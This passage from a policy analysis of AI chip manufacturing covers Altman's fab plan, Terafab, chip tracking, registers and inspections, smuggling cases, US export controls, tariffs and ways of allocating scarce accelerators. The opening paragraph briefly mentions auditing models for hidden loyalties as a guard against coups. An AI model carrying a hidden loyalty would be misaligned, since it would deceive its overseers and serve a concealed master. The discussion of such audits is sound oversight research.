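Wide access also helps people who try to prevent misuse. Software companies can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Researchers outside the big companies can test models and look for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits to prevent coups. They also want AI companies to share their best systems with several stakeholders, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

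Defenders gain most when they can fix the weakness that an attacker would use. In hacking, a defender with the same AI system as the attacker can often find the same flaw and fix it. The defender still has to install the fix quickly, and many hospitals and small businesses take months to do so. Biological weapons are harder to counter, because a vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute than a virus does to spread. For this reason, Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up.

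Plentiful chips would help auditors who can't afford them now. Vipra and Myers West reported that the largest model built at a university had used only 1 percent as much compute as the largest industry model. Researchers with so little compute can't easily repeat a company's experiments or check its claims. But auditors also need the company's permission to examine its models, and without it they couldn't detect a hidden loyalty in a model, however cheap chips became.

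A government could help auditors by renting a few thousand accelerators for them and requiring AI companies to give them access. This would be much cheaper than a network of fabs, and it wouldn't give attackers more computing power. The benefits to defenders are therefore a good argument for widening access to existing compute, but a weaker one for building more factories.

### Which dangers would the proposed factories reduce?

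The plans would affect these dangers differently because they spread different things. The last row of the next table describes a hypothetical network for comparison.

| Plan | A state cuts off a rival | One developer gets far ahead | Outsiders misuse chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC plants abroad, with one AI company as main buyer | Host governments gain leverage | More likely | Little change |
| Terafab | Its owners become less vulnerable | More likely if it reaches full size | Little change |
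| New, independent foundries that sell to many buyers | Less likely, though ASML remains a chokepoint | Less likely | More likely, mainly by states and well-funded groups |

Altman's 2024 plan, with TSMC as the main operator and OpenAI as a large buyer, was close to the first row. Suppose one AI company takes 60 percent of the output and four others take 10 percent each. The concentration index for buyers is $60^2 + 4 \times 10^2 = 4{,}000$, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized buyers, regardless of how many countries the fabs are in.

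Moving the fabs abroad would change which governments have power over them. Each host could block exports from the plants on its territory, as China did with Nexperia. American officials had a similar worry about giving Abu Dhabi too much influence over AI. Having several hosts would make it harder for any one of them to cut off the world's supply. But the plan would do little to disperse control, because TSMC would still decide how to allocate its production, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands would keep their authority over TSMC and ASML.

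Terafab would be a new chipmaker, but it is meant mainly to supply its owners. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk is bringing in Tesla, SpaceX, xAI together for his semiconductor* (2026) reported at the launch that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, would use most of the output, and that Musk had assigned about 80 percent of it to computing in space. Other developers, researchers and countries without compute would get few of these chips, if any.

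The plan would reduce the danger that a supplier or rival could cut off Musk's companies' chip supply. By adding a fourth well-supplied developer, it could also help prevent OpenAI, Google or another developer from getting so far ahead that nobody could resist it.

But at its full planned size, Terafab could itself create a dangerous concentration of compute. It would make enough logic chips each year for about 150 gigawatts of compute, while the whole world now makes enough for about 20. If other manufacturers didn't increase their output, Musk's companies would receive 88 percent of the world's new AI compute. To match Terafab, the others would have to increase their output 7.5-fold, or by about 40 percent a year for six years. That is possible while demand is so strong, and Terafab will probably miss its target by a wide margin. Its first phase would supply only a fraction of the planned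 total and wouldn't put its owners in a dominant position.

Combining so many steps in one group of companies would also remove some outside checks. A developer that rents its compute depends on a cloud company that could cut off its access within hours. One that buys its chips depends on Nvidia and TSMC for new ones, although they can't switch off those it already has. If Musk's companies designed and made the chips, owned the data centres and trained the models, no cloud company or outside chip supplier could refuse them. Intel could withdraw its process and ASML its service engineers, but these would be slow ways to stop someone already misusing AI.

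The hypothetical network of independent foundries would do the most to prevent any one company or government from controlling AI, but it would also make it easiest for a hostile state to buy large amounts of compute. Screening large orders would reduce that danger only if all the foundries and their customers took part, since a hostile state would need only one careless seller. None of the current projects comes close to such a network. Rapidus in Japan would be a new, independent maker of advanced chips, but it has not yet shown that it can produce them in volume.

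## Could AI chips still be tracked if more factories made them?

Governments could probably track AI chips from dozens of factories if every country with a factory let inspectors in. If one large country refused, it could hide far more chips than inspectors would miss everywhere else. Much of this is still a proposal, since no international agreement on inspecting chip factories exists. Smugglers already move restricted chips, even though very few plants make them.

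### What makes computing power governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control AI more easily through chips than through data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large amounts of compute are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also quantifiable, because regulators can count them and measure how many operations each one does. Finally, only a few companies make chips, which strengthens the other three properties.

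The paper came out in February 2024, when Sam Altman was trying to get dozens of chip factories built. Five of its 19 authors worked at his company, OpenAI.

A wider network would weaken the fourth property most, though the extent would depend on who owns the plants. If TSMC built ten more fabs, regulators would have more buildings to visit but would still deal with one company, whereas ten new foundry companies in ten countries would each keep their own records and answer to a different government.

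Excludability would also weaken, because keeping chips out of a whole country would require every government with a fab to cooperate. A cloud company could still cut off a customer. The other two properties would change less, since a data centre needs the same amount of electricity wherever its chips come from, and a chip's speed is no harder to measure. Total computing power would be harder to work out, though, because inspectors would have to add up figures from more companies.

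### Barnett's case for keeping production concentrated

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it so that they keep the ability to restrain AI development if they later decide it has become too dangerous. A limit on training works only if new chips go to data centres that inspectors can monitor, which is easier to ensure when the chips come from a few known plants. He thinks governments would find it difficult to regain this ability if they lost it.

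He therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, to slow the spread of fabs to more countries. At a minimum, he wants governments to allow the equipment to go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with future verification. This would presumably allow many new fabs in countries such as Japan and Germany. But it is hard to predict who will comply, because a fab can outlast several governments and no government can promise much about an agreement that hasn't been negotiated yet.

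*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by controlling chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The reason given is that chips last only a few years, while a country that joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making them for much longer. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Under these rules, either the United States or China could have blocked a plan like Altman's.

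The concentration that helps inspectors also exposes buyers to a disaster in Taiwan. Barnett's argument is therefore a reason to choose sites for new fabs carefully, but it doesn't by itself show that the world should have fewer fabs.

### From the wafer to the register

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could track chips from the factory to their owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or below. International inspectors could monitor the key machines in all of them by video, much as inspectors monitor nuclear fuel.

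Counting wafers isn't enough, because the number of working chips also depends on the yield. In the earlier example, a wafer had room for about 65 large dies, of which 42 worked. Ten million accelerators with two dies each would then take about 476,000 wafers. If inspectors were wrong about the yield by a single percentage point, their count would be off by

$$\frac{476{,}000 \times 65 \times 0.01}{2} \approx 155{,}000 \text{ accelerators}$$

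They would therefore need to count the working dies after testing and again at packaging. Memory sales provide a separate check. If each accelerator uses eight stacks of HBM, 155,000 accelerators need 1.24 million stacks, and the memory makers' sales records should show where those went. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of HBM production, logic production, testing, packaging and server assembly.

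Terafab would carry out every production step on one site, so inspectors would have fewer shipments to follow but no outside supplier's records to compare with Terafab's own.

Someone has to be responsible for wafers and dies at every step as they move between plants. Under Shavit's scheme, the last holder would have to answer for any that go missing, until the finished chip reaches its owner. The owner's name would go into a register next to the chip's unique number, and later owners would have to report resales and damage.

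Under the draft agreement, members would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in the register, and would then update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few private individuals.

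Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add a permanent identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. They also worry that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a register, and ask whether small owners could be exempt.

A secret fab could in principle make chips that never enter the register, which Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips". They think it would be very hard to build such a fab anywhere near the leading edge. Shavit suggests detecting new plants by watching deliveries of lithography machines. Even with many more fabs, this would work well for EUV machines as long as ASML remained the only seller.

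### What inspectors can find in data centres

Inspectors can compare the register with the chips in a data centre without checking every rack. If 0.5 percent of an owner's registered chips have gone missing, a random sample of 600 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.995^{600} \approx 0.95$$

The sample can be almost the same size for an owner with a million chips as for one with 100,000. But sampling can't reveal unregistered chips, so governments would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

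Small errors matter because there are so many chips. A 0.5 percent error in a count of ten million may leave 50,000 unaccounted for. Clerical mistakes or lost equipment will explain some of these, but inspectors can't assume they explain all of them.

Fifty thousand chips are enough for a large training cluster. The draft agreement bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform that many. A cluster of 50,000 has 3,125 times as many chips and, if they worked together as efficiently, would reach the limit in less than six hours.

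At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the cluster would draw 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of this size existed in 2023, so intelligence services would have a good chance of finding the cluster if all the chips were in one place. Splitting the chips among smaller sites would make them harder to find, but it would also make them harder to use for a single training run. Barnett warns that AI companies are still publishing research on training across several sites, which could remove that obstacle.

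Scher and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total. A 0.5 percent error would leave 50,000 chips unaccounted for if the world made ten million, and 500,000 if it made 100 million. Inspectors would have to become ten times as accurate to keep the gap at 50,000, even if all the extra chips came from existing plants.

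### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip can also exchange signals with a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The round-trip time to a server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company wasn't in China.

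Nvidia already has a similar tool, called Fleet Intelligence. Data centre operators install a program that sends information about their GPUs to Nvidia. The tool estimates a GPU's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On Nvidia's two newest generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains.

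Nvidia's monitoring tool was voluntary at first and couldn't switch off a GPU. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded that the tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would become compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, but gave no start date.

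TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Even if each of 100,000 GPUs had the computing power of three H100s, together they would be only 1.5 percent of that total.

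The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks of this kind for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

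The location checks could be weak. The committee's version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it accept periodic audits instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that audits should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, so that owners can't prepare.

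Chip companies have disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds is better evidence that basic location reports are feasible.

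Reports that could withstand a determined government are much harder to achieve. Owners with enough skill and money can defeat many kinds of monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could resist a state working in secret. Until then, they expect inspectors to need physical access.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in another country without importing any. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese firms from avoiding the export controls this way.

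More factories would hardly affect location checks, because the company that designs a chip decides which tracking features it has. Nvidia's GPUs can report their location the same way whether they are made in Arizona or Taiwan. A new chip designer outside the reach of American law would affect tracking more than a new factory would.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

The public figures describe particular cases, and some are only allegations. The third column below converts the sums into H100s at about $31,000 each, based on a price of $500,000 for sixteen. This is only a rough guide to scale, because some of the money was spent on other models and equipment.

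| Case | Value | Equivalent in H100s | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that the non-profit C4ADS traced through regional trade routes, 2022 to 2025 | $13.4 million | About 430 | Tom's Hardware |
| Eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals above $100 million | At least $800 million | At least 26,000 | Office of Senator Mike Rounds |
| Hardware purchases linked to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore | $4.6 billion | About 147,000 | Tom's Hardware |

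The Megaspeed figure covers everything the company is said to have bought, not chips that investigators have shown to be in China. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says his company has counted all its GPUs at Megaspeed.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. At the price used in the table, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.6 billion. If the charges are right, this one scheme was at least as large as the counting error in the example.

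These cases can't be added together to get a total, because they may overlap and they leave out smugglers who weren't caught. The politicians who publicise the figures also want stricter laws. Rounds, for example, sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected in smuggling cases. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill still needed House approval.

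Even so, the cases show that tracking is weakest after chips are sold. TSMC made nearly all of these chips in a small number of plants, but that didn't prevent the smuggling, because the smugglers got the chips from buyers and resellers. Barnett also thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold. A register and surprise inspections of buyers would probably do more to reduce today's smuggling than a limit on new fabs.

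### Could new fabs improve oversight?

New plants could make tracking easier if, before construction, governments agreed on inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. Chipmakers could likewise design new fabs with cameras and counting points, which should be cheaper than adding them to a plant running at full capacity.

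Governments could also be more willing to accept inspectors if they were promised fabs in return. Under the draft agreement, members could make and own AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor chipmaking machines. Countries without nuclear weapons accept a similar bargain when they open their reactors to the IAEA. A supplier country would still have leverage after delivering the machines, because fabs need ongoing parts and service.

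Inspecting chips would be harder than inspecting missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. Those checks were enough for missiles. A finished wafer is light enough to carry out by hand, so chip inspectors would need to work inside the fab, where manufacturers guard their most valuable secrets. TSMC and Intel would probably resist this unless their customers or governments insisted.

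Taiwan's unusual status need not prevent an agreement. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its fabs.

The fabs now being built in Arizona, Texas, Germany and Japan are not part of any such bargain. Each one that opens without an inspection agreement is a missed chance to ask for one while the owner still needs permits, subsidies and machines.

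### Has restriction led China to build its own chips?

Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing compute. If a country such as China can't buy chips or the machines that make them, it has more reason to develop its own, and outsiders may then be unable to count what it makes.

China has an alternative supply chain. SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV machines, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies already produce some notable AI chips. The memory maker CXMT is aiming for 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Reaching that target could also help China make its own HBM.

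China's effort to build a chip industry began about a decade ago, well before the American export controls of October 2022. The controls may have given the effort more urgency and more customers, but China would probably have wanted its own AI chips even if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

Smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still can't get enough good accelerators at home, since they would otherwise have little reason to risk dealing with smugglers. Nvidia also earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, even though it had stopped selling the H200, the best model that American rules allowed. It is hard to be more certain because outsiders can only estimate how many accelerators China's own fabs make each year.

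The restriction has also been partial. Chinese chipmakers are still expanding with imported machines, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. China's experience over the past few years therefore doesn't show what would happen if a country lost access to nearly all chipmaking equipment rather than just the best.

That could change with the Match Act, which congressional leaders also agreed to attach to the defence bill. It would restrict sales of older lithography systems and advanced etching tools to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Current controls focus mostly on individual plants, but the bill would also cover whole companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, to stop them buying machines for an old plant and moving them to an advanced one. The April version gave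 allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States acted alone. Eastland reports that lawmakers have since replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement for American permission.

For some years, the Match Act would probably reduce the number of AI chips that China can make, but it could also make those chips harder to track later. Deliveries from ASML and other foreign suppliers now give outsiders a fair idea of how much Chinese fabs can produce. If China learned to make its own lithography machines, outsiders would lose that information and the leverage they get from supplying spare parts. The loss would be serious but gradual, because EUV lithography took decades to develop.

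### Plants or governments?

The next table separates the effect of adding plants from the effect of a government refusing access to inspectors. It assumes that the world makes ten million AI chips a year in plants of equal size, and that inspectors miss 0.5 percent of the chips wherever they have access.

| Network | Missed in inspected plants | Made in the closed plant | Total not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
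| 5 plants, all inspected | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 40 plants, all inspected | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 5 plants, one closed to inspectors | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,040,000 |
| 40 plants, one closed to inspectors | 48,750 | 250,000 | 298,750 |

If inspectors have full access, a network with eight times as many plants leaves the same number of chips unverified. The larger network would cost more to inspect, but the IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, so 40 fabs would not be an unusual number to inspect. In either network, a single plant closed to inspectors greatly increases the number of unverified chips. Outsiders could estimate that plant's output from its machines and electricity use, but they couldn't verify where the chips went.

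If more countries host fabs, at least one is more likely to refuse inspectors. If each country had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 14 percent with three countries and 46 percent with twelve. Grouping new fabs in three or four regions would therefore suit inspectors as well as manufacturers, provided those regions cooperate.

Barnett thinks the world could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. That could plausibly work on a small country that depends on imported machines, but it is much less likely to work on China, which is why his plan relies on an agreement between the United States and China. Such an agreement is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite their mutual distrust. If China joined one, inspectors could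 handle many new fabs. China's own production would go uncounted if it stayed out, even if other countries were kept from having fabs.

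## Who would decide where the factories stand and who gets the chips?

No single authority would decide. Investors, host governments, local councils and chipmakers each control part of a fab project. The US government can block more than anyone else, because its rules also apply to American technology used in fabs and data centres abroad. When chips are scarce, the seller chooses who gets them from among the customers that governments permit. Pax Silica, a US-led group of states that wants to secure the AI supply chain, has so far placed almost no binding obligations on its members.

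### Who may invest

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It also reviews purchases of land near military bases, and smaller stakes in companies that work on critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. A full case can take 45 days of review and another 45 of investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

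Altman's plan would have come under the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) if Gulf investors had bought into an American company that owned the fabs. A fab in Abu Dhabi built with Abu Dhabi's money isn't an investment in the United States, so CFIUS couldn't have reviewed it. American officials could still have stopped it, because the fab would have needed American machines and software. According to heise online, American officials didn't want chip factories in the Arab world, partly because they feared stronger Chinese influence there. No formal review of the plan has become public, and Altman changed the plan before one was needed.

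Much of the concern was about G42. Mike Gallagher's request for possible sanctions covered the company and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates, Ludlow and colleagues report. He also worried about its relationship with the Chinese genetics company BGI and about risks to research at American universities. These were one lawmaker's allegations, and the US government has since moved closer to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which now belongs to Pax Silica. But the US still controls which companies in the UAE can receive advanced chips.

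Other governments have similar powers. Britain ordered Nexperia to sell its fab in Newport, Wales, in 2022, and the Dutch government intervened in the same company in 2025 under a law on the supply of goods. A network spread over a dozen countries would need each government's consent, and some could withdraw it after the plants had opened.

### Where a plant may stand

A host government can refuse a fab, and sometimes the manufacturer's home government can too. Taiwan's government has to approve TSMC's large investments abroad, and its policy is to keep the newest manufacturing process in Taiwan.

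The United States uses tariffs to attract fabs. A 25 percent duty took effect on 15 January 2026 under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports that threaten national security (Foley Hoag, *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, 2026). The duty covers only a narrow group of advanced chips and products that contain them. It also has seven exemptions, including one for data centres in the United States (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore import accelerators from Taiwan without paying the duty.

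That exemption is provisional. The Commerce Department's report on whether to keep it was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Its members include large cloud companies that would have to pay the duty, so the estimate is probably high.

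#### The agreement with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan agreed to a trade deal on the day the duty took effect. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit, according to Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. He threatened a tariff of about 100 percent on companies that don't build there.

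The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* explains the quotas. While a company is building American fabs, it can import 2.5 times their planned capacity from Taiwan free of the chip tariff. After they open, it can import 1.5 times what they make. Suppose a company has a share $s$ of its capacity in the United States and the rest in Taiwan. All its Taiwanese output can enter tariff-free when

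$$1.5s \geq 1 - s, \quad \text{or} \quad s \geq 0.4$$

The Bernstein analyst Mark Li gave the same threshold of 40 percent for TSMC. But TSMC also sells to other countries. If only half of its Taiwanese output went to the United States, having 25 percent of its capacity in the United States would be enough.

The deal puts less pressure on TSMC than these numbers suggest. Taiwan's deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the investment figure was based on companies' existing plans, and TSMC said it would still base its decisions on the market. ANI's *Taiwan gets preferential treatment for chip exports to US under MOU* reports that in May 2026 Cheng was hoping to have the preferential treatment confirmed, and that the United States had no timetable for a wider chip tariff. Until that tariff exists, a quota for avoiding it has little value. Lutnick has said he still wants a broad tariff that exempts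 companies committed to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

The deal also cut the general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, but a month later the Supreme Court struck down most of the president's sweeping tariffs. On 25 November the administration proposed replacements for 14 trading partners, including Taiwan, all listed in News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). Chips, servers and most chipmaking machines would be exempt, though those from China would face an additional duty, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. A final decision on the proposal is due by 11 March 2027.

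A company earns a quota only for capacity in the United States. TSMC's plants in Kumamoto and Dresden don't count, so the agreement encourages a second large location in the United States more than a global network.

#### Land, water and power

Local opposition can stop a fab that a national government wants. In October 2023, TSMC gave up plans for a site in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested against losing their land. Local governments can also make a site more attractive. Phoenix agreed to spend about $205 million on roads, water and sewers for TSMC's first Arizona fab, and two Texas school districts voted for Terafab's tax relief. A company with a site and a permit still needs local utilities to supply enough water and electricity, and other customers may object if they have to pay for it.

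People with little political power may have no such veto. In the Philippines, the government plans a Pax Silica industrial hub on land that includes 1,620 hectares in Capas, Tarlac. Opponents say the project would displace the Aeta Hanguey, an indigenous community, from their ancestral land. Head Topics' *SCRAP Pax Silica Coalition Opposes US-Led Tech Initiative in Manila* reports that a state development authority told residents to leave by December 2026. Opponents complain that neither government has published a plan. This account comes mostly from the protesters, but it raises a fair question about who consents to a site when two national governments negotiate it.

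### Who runs the plant

A factory's owner normally chooses its operator, but few companies can run a leading-edge fab. A company that owns the necessary manufacturing process, such as TSMC, can therefore impose its own terms on an investor with far more money.

Governments attach conditions to the money they give chipmakers. A company that takes money under the American CHIPS Act must agree not to substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The government can demand its money back if the company breaks that promise, or if it does joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations. Companies that receive more than $150 million may also have to give the government a share of any profits far above their forecasts. These conditions limit where a manufacturer can expand, but they leave it free to choose its customers.

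In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. It took no board seat, but it has the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business. The government now decides on export licences for the industry while owning part of one manufacturer, so Intel's competitors, including TSMC, have reason to watch its decisions closely.

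#### What competition law can reach

Akimitsu argues that antitrust authorities can't reach the most concentrated steps in the chain because those steps are under foreign or state control. He also finds that regulators have paid most attention to AI models, where concentration is lowest. His argument holds for market positions that companies already hold, since no American court is likely to break up ASML and a large market share is not in itself illegal in the United States or the European Union.

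Authorities have much more power over new deals, even those between foreign companies. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the British chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. Intel dropped its purchase of Israel's Tower Semiconductor in 2023 because China had not approved it.

A network like Altman's could run into trouble with competition authorities. If TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix met to agree how many fabs each would build, competitors would be deciding together how much to produce, which competition law normally forbids. A 1993 American law limits the damages courts can award against joint production ventures, but only if their main plants are in the United States. The organisers could avoid much of the risk by signing a separate contract with each manufacturer.

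### Which buyers governments allow

American export controls apply to advanced chips made abroad if their design or production relies on American technology, as it does at nearly all leading-edge fabs. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think buyers are more likely to pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the supplier sends monthly reports. A separate licence requirement applies to the UAE and exempts only entities that the United States has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

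Under the same rule, a foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips if their designer isn't on an approved list or in an authorised category. Designers based in Israel can't qualify for that category and have to get individual approval. A new foundry in Germany or India would have to follow the same rules if it used American tools, so building fabs in more countries wouldn't free their customers from American control.

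The previous administration had planned something closer to a global quota. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, put countries in tiers: eighteen favoured countries would have faced few limits, and many others could have received only a set amount of computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally abolished it.

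American rules also put American customers ahead of Chinese ones when chips are scarce. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, lets companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Each applicant has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States, which limits them to a third of the combined total.

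The capacity condition could be much stricter than the cap. When TSMC's lines are full, almost any wafer used for a Chinese order could have gone to an American one, so a strict official could refuse nearly every application. The rule also requires testing in the United States before export. The 25 percent import duty would presumably apply to an H200 made in Taiwan when it arrives for testing, because the data centre exemption covers only American data centres.

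### How sellers share out scarce chips

Chipmakers and designers decide which permitted buyers' orders to fill. A customer can move up the queue by signing a long contract, paying a deposit or financing a production line, which favours companies with a lot of cash. A designer such as Nvidia could also favour companies that don't design rival chips, and a foundry may serve a customer of 20 years before a newcomer that offers more for a single order.

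In this invented example, a supplier has 100,000 accelerators to sell at a list price of $40,000 each. A large AI company wants 80,000 and would pay up to $60,000 each. A cloud company wants 60,000 and would pay up to $50,000. Start-ups want 20,000 between them and would pay up to $45,000, and universities want 10,000 but can afford only $20,000. In the first row of the table, the supplier serves the richest customers first.

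| Method | AI company | Cloud company | Start-ups | Universities | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's choice | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| Auction | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Quota: no buyer gets over 40% | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 10% reserved for public use | 80,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $40,000, half of it paid by the state for universities |

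The auction sends the chips to the same two buyers as before. It mainly moves $1 billion from them to the seller, which could then afford to expand sooner. Everyone could also see the shortage, since the price would be public. But a rich company could bid more than the chips are worth to it to keep them from a competitor.

The quota helps the cloud company and the start-ups at the expense of the largest buyer. By the buyers' own valuations, the chips are worth $5.3 billion under the quota and $5.8 billion under the auction. The difference doesn't prove that the quota is wasteful, because what a buyer will pay depends on its wealth as well as on how useful the chips would be. But a quota is hard to police, because the AI company could buy through subsidiaries or rent chips from the start-ups.

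In the example, reserving a tenth of the chips costs the government $200 million and gives universities access they would not get under the auction or the quota. The total value is $5.5 billion, so the reserve loses less value than the quota does. Officials would have to decide which researchers deserve the chips, and they might favour well-connected institutions.

Governments already have some power to reserve production in an emergency. Under the European Chips Act, once EU governments declare a chip crisis, the European Commission can order certain subsidised plants to serve critical customers first. TSMC's Dresden plant accepted this duty in return for its German subsidy. The US Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, has let presidents put defence orders ahead of private ones at American plants. A country that hosts a fab can therefore get priority for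 its orders even if a foreign company owns the fab.

### Who answers for how the chips are used?

Until recently, a data centre outside China could usually rent its chips to a Chinese company without an American licence. The November rule requires a licence if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

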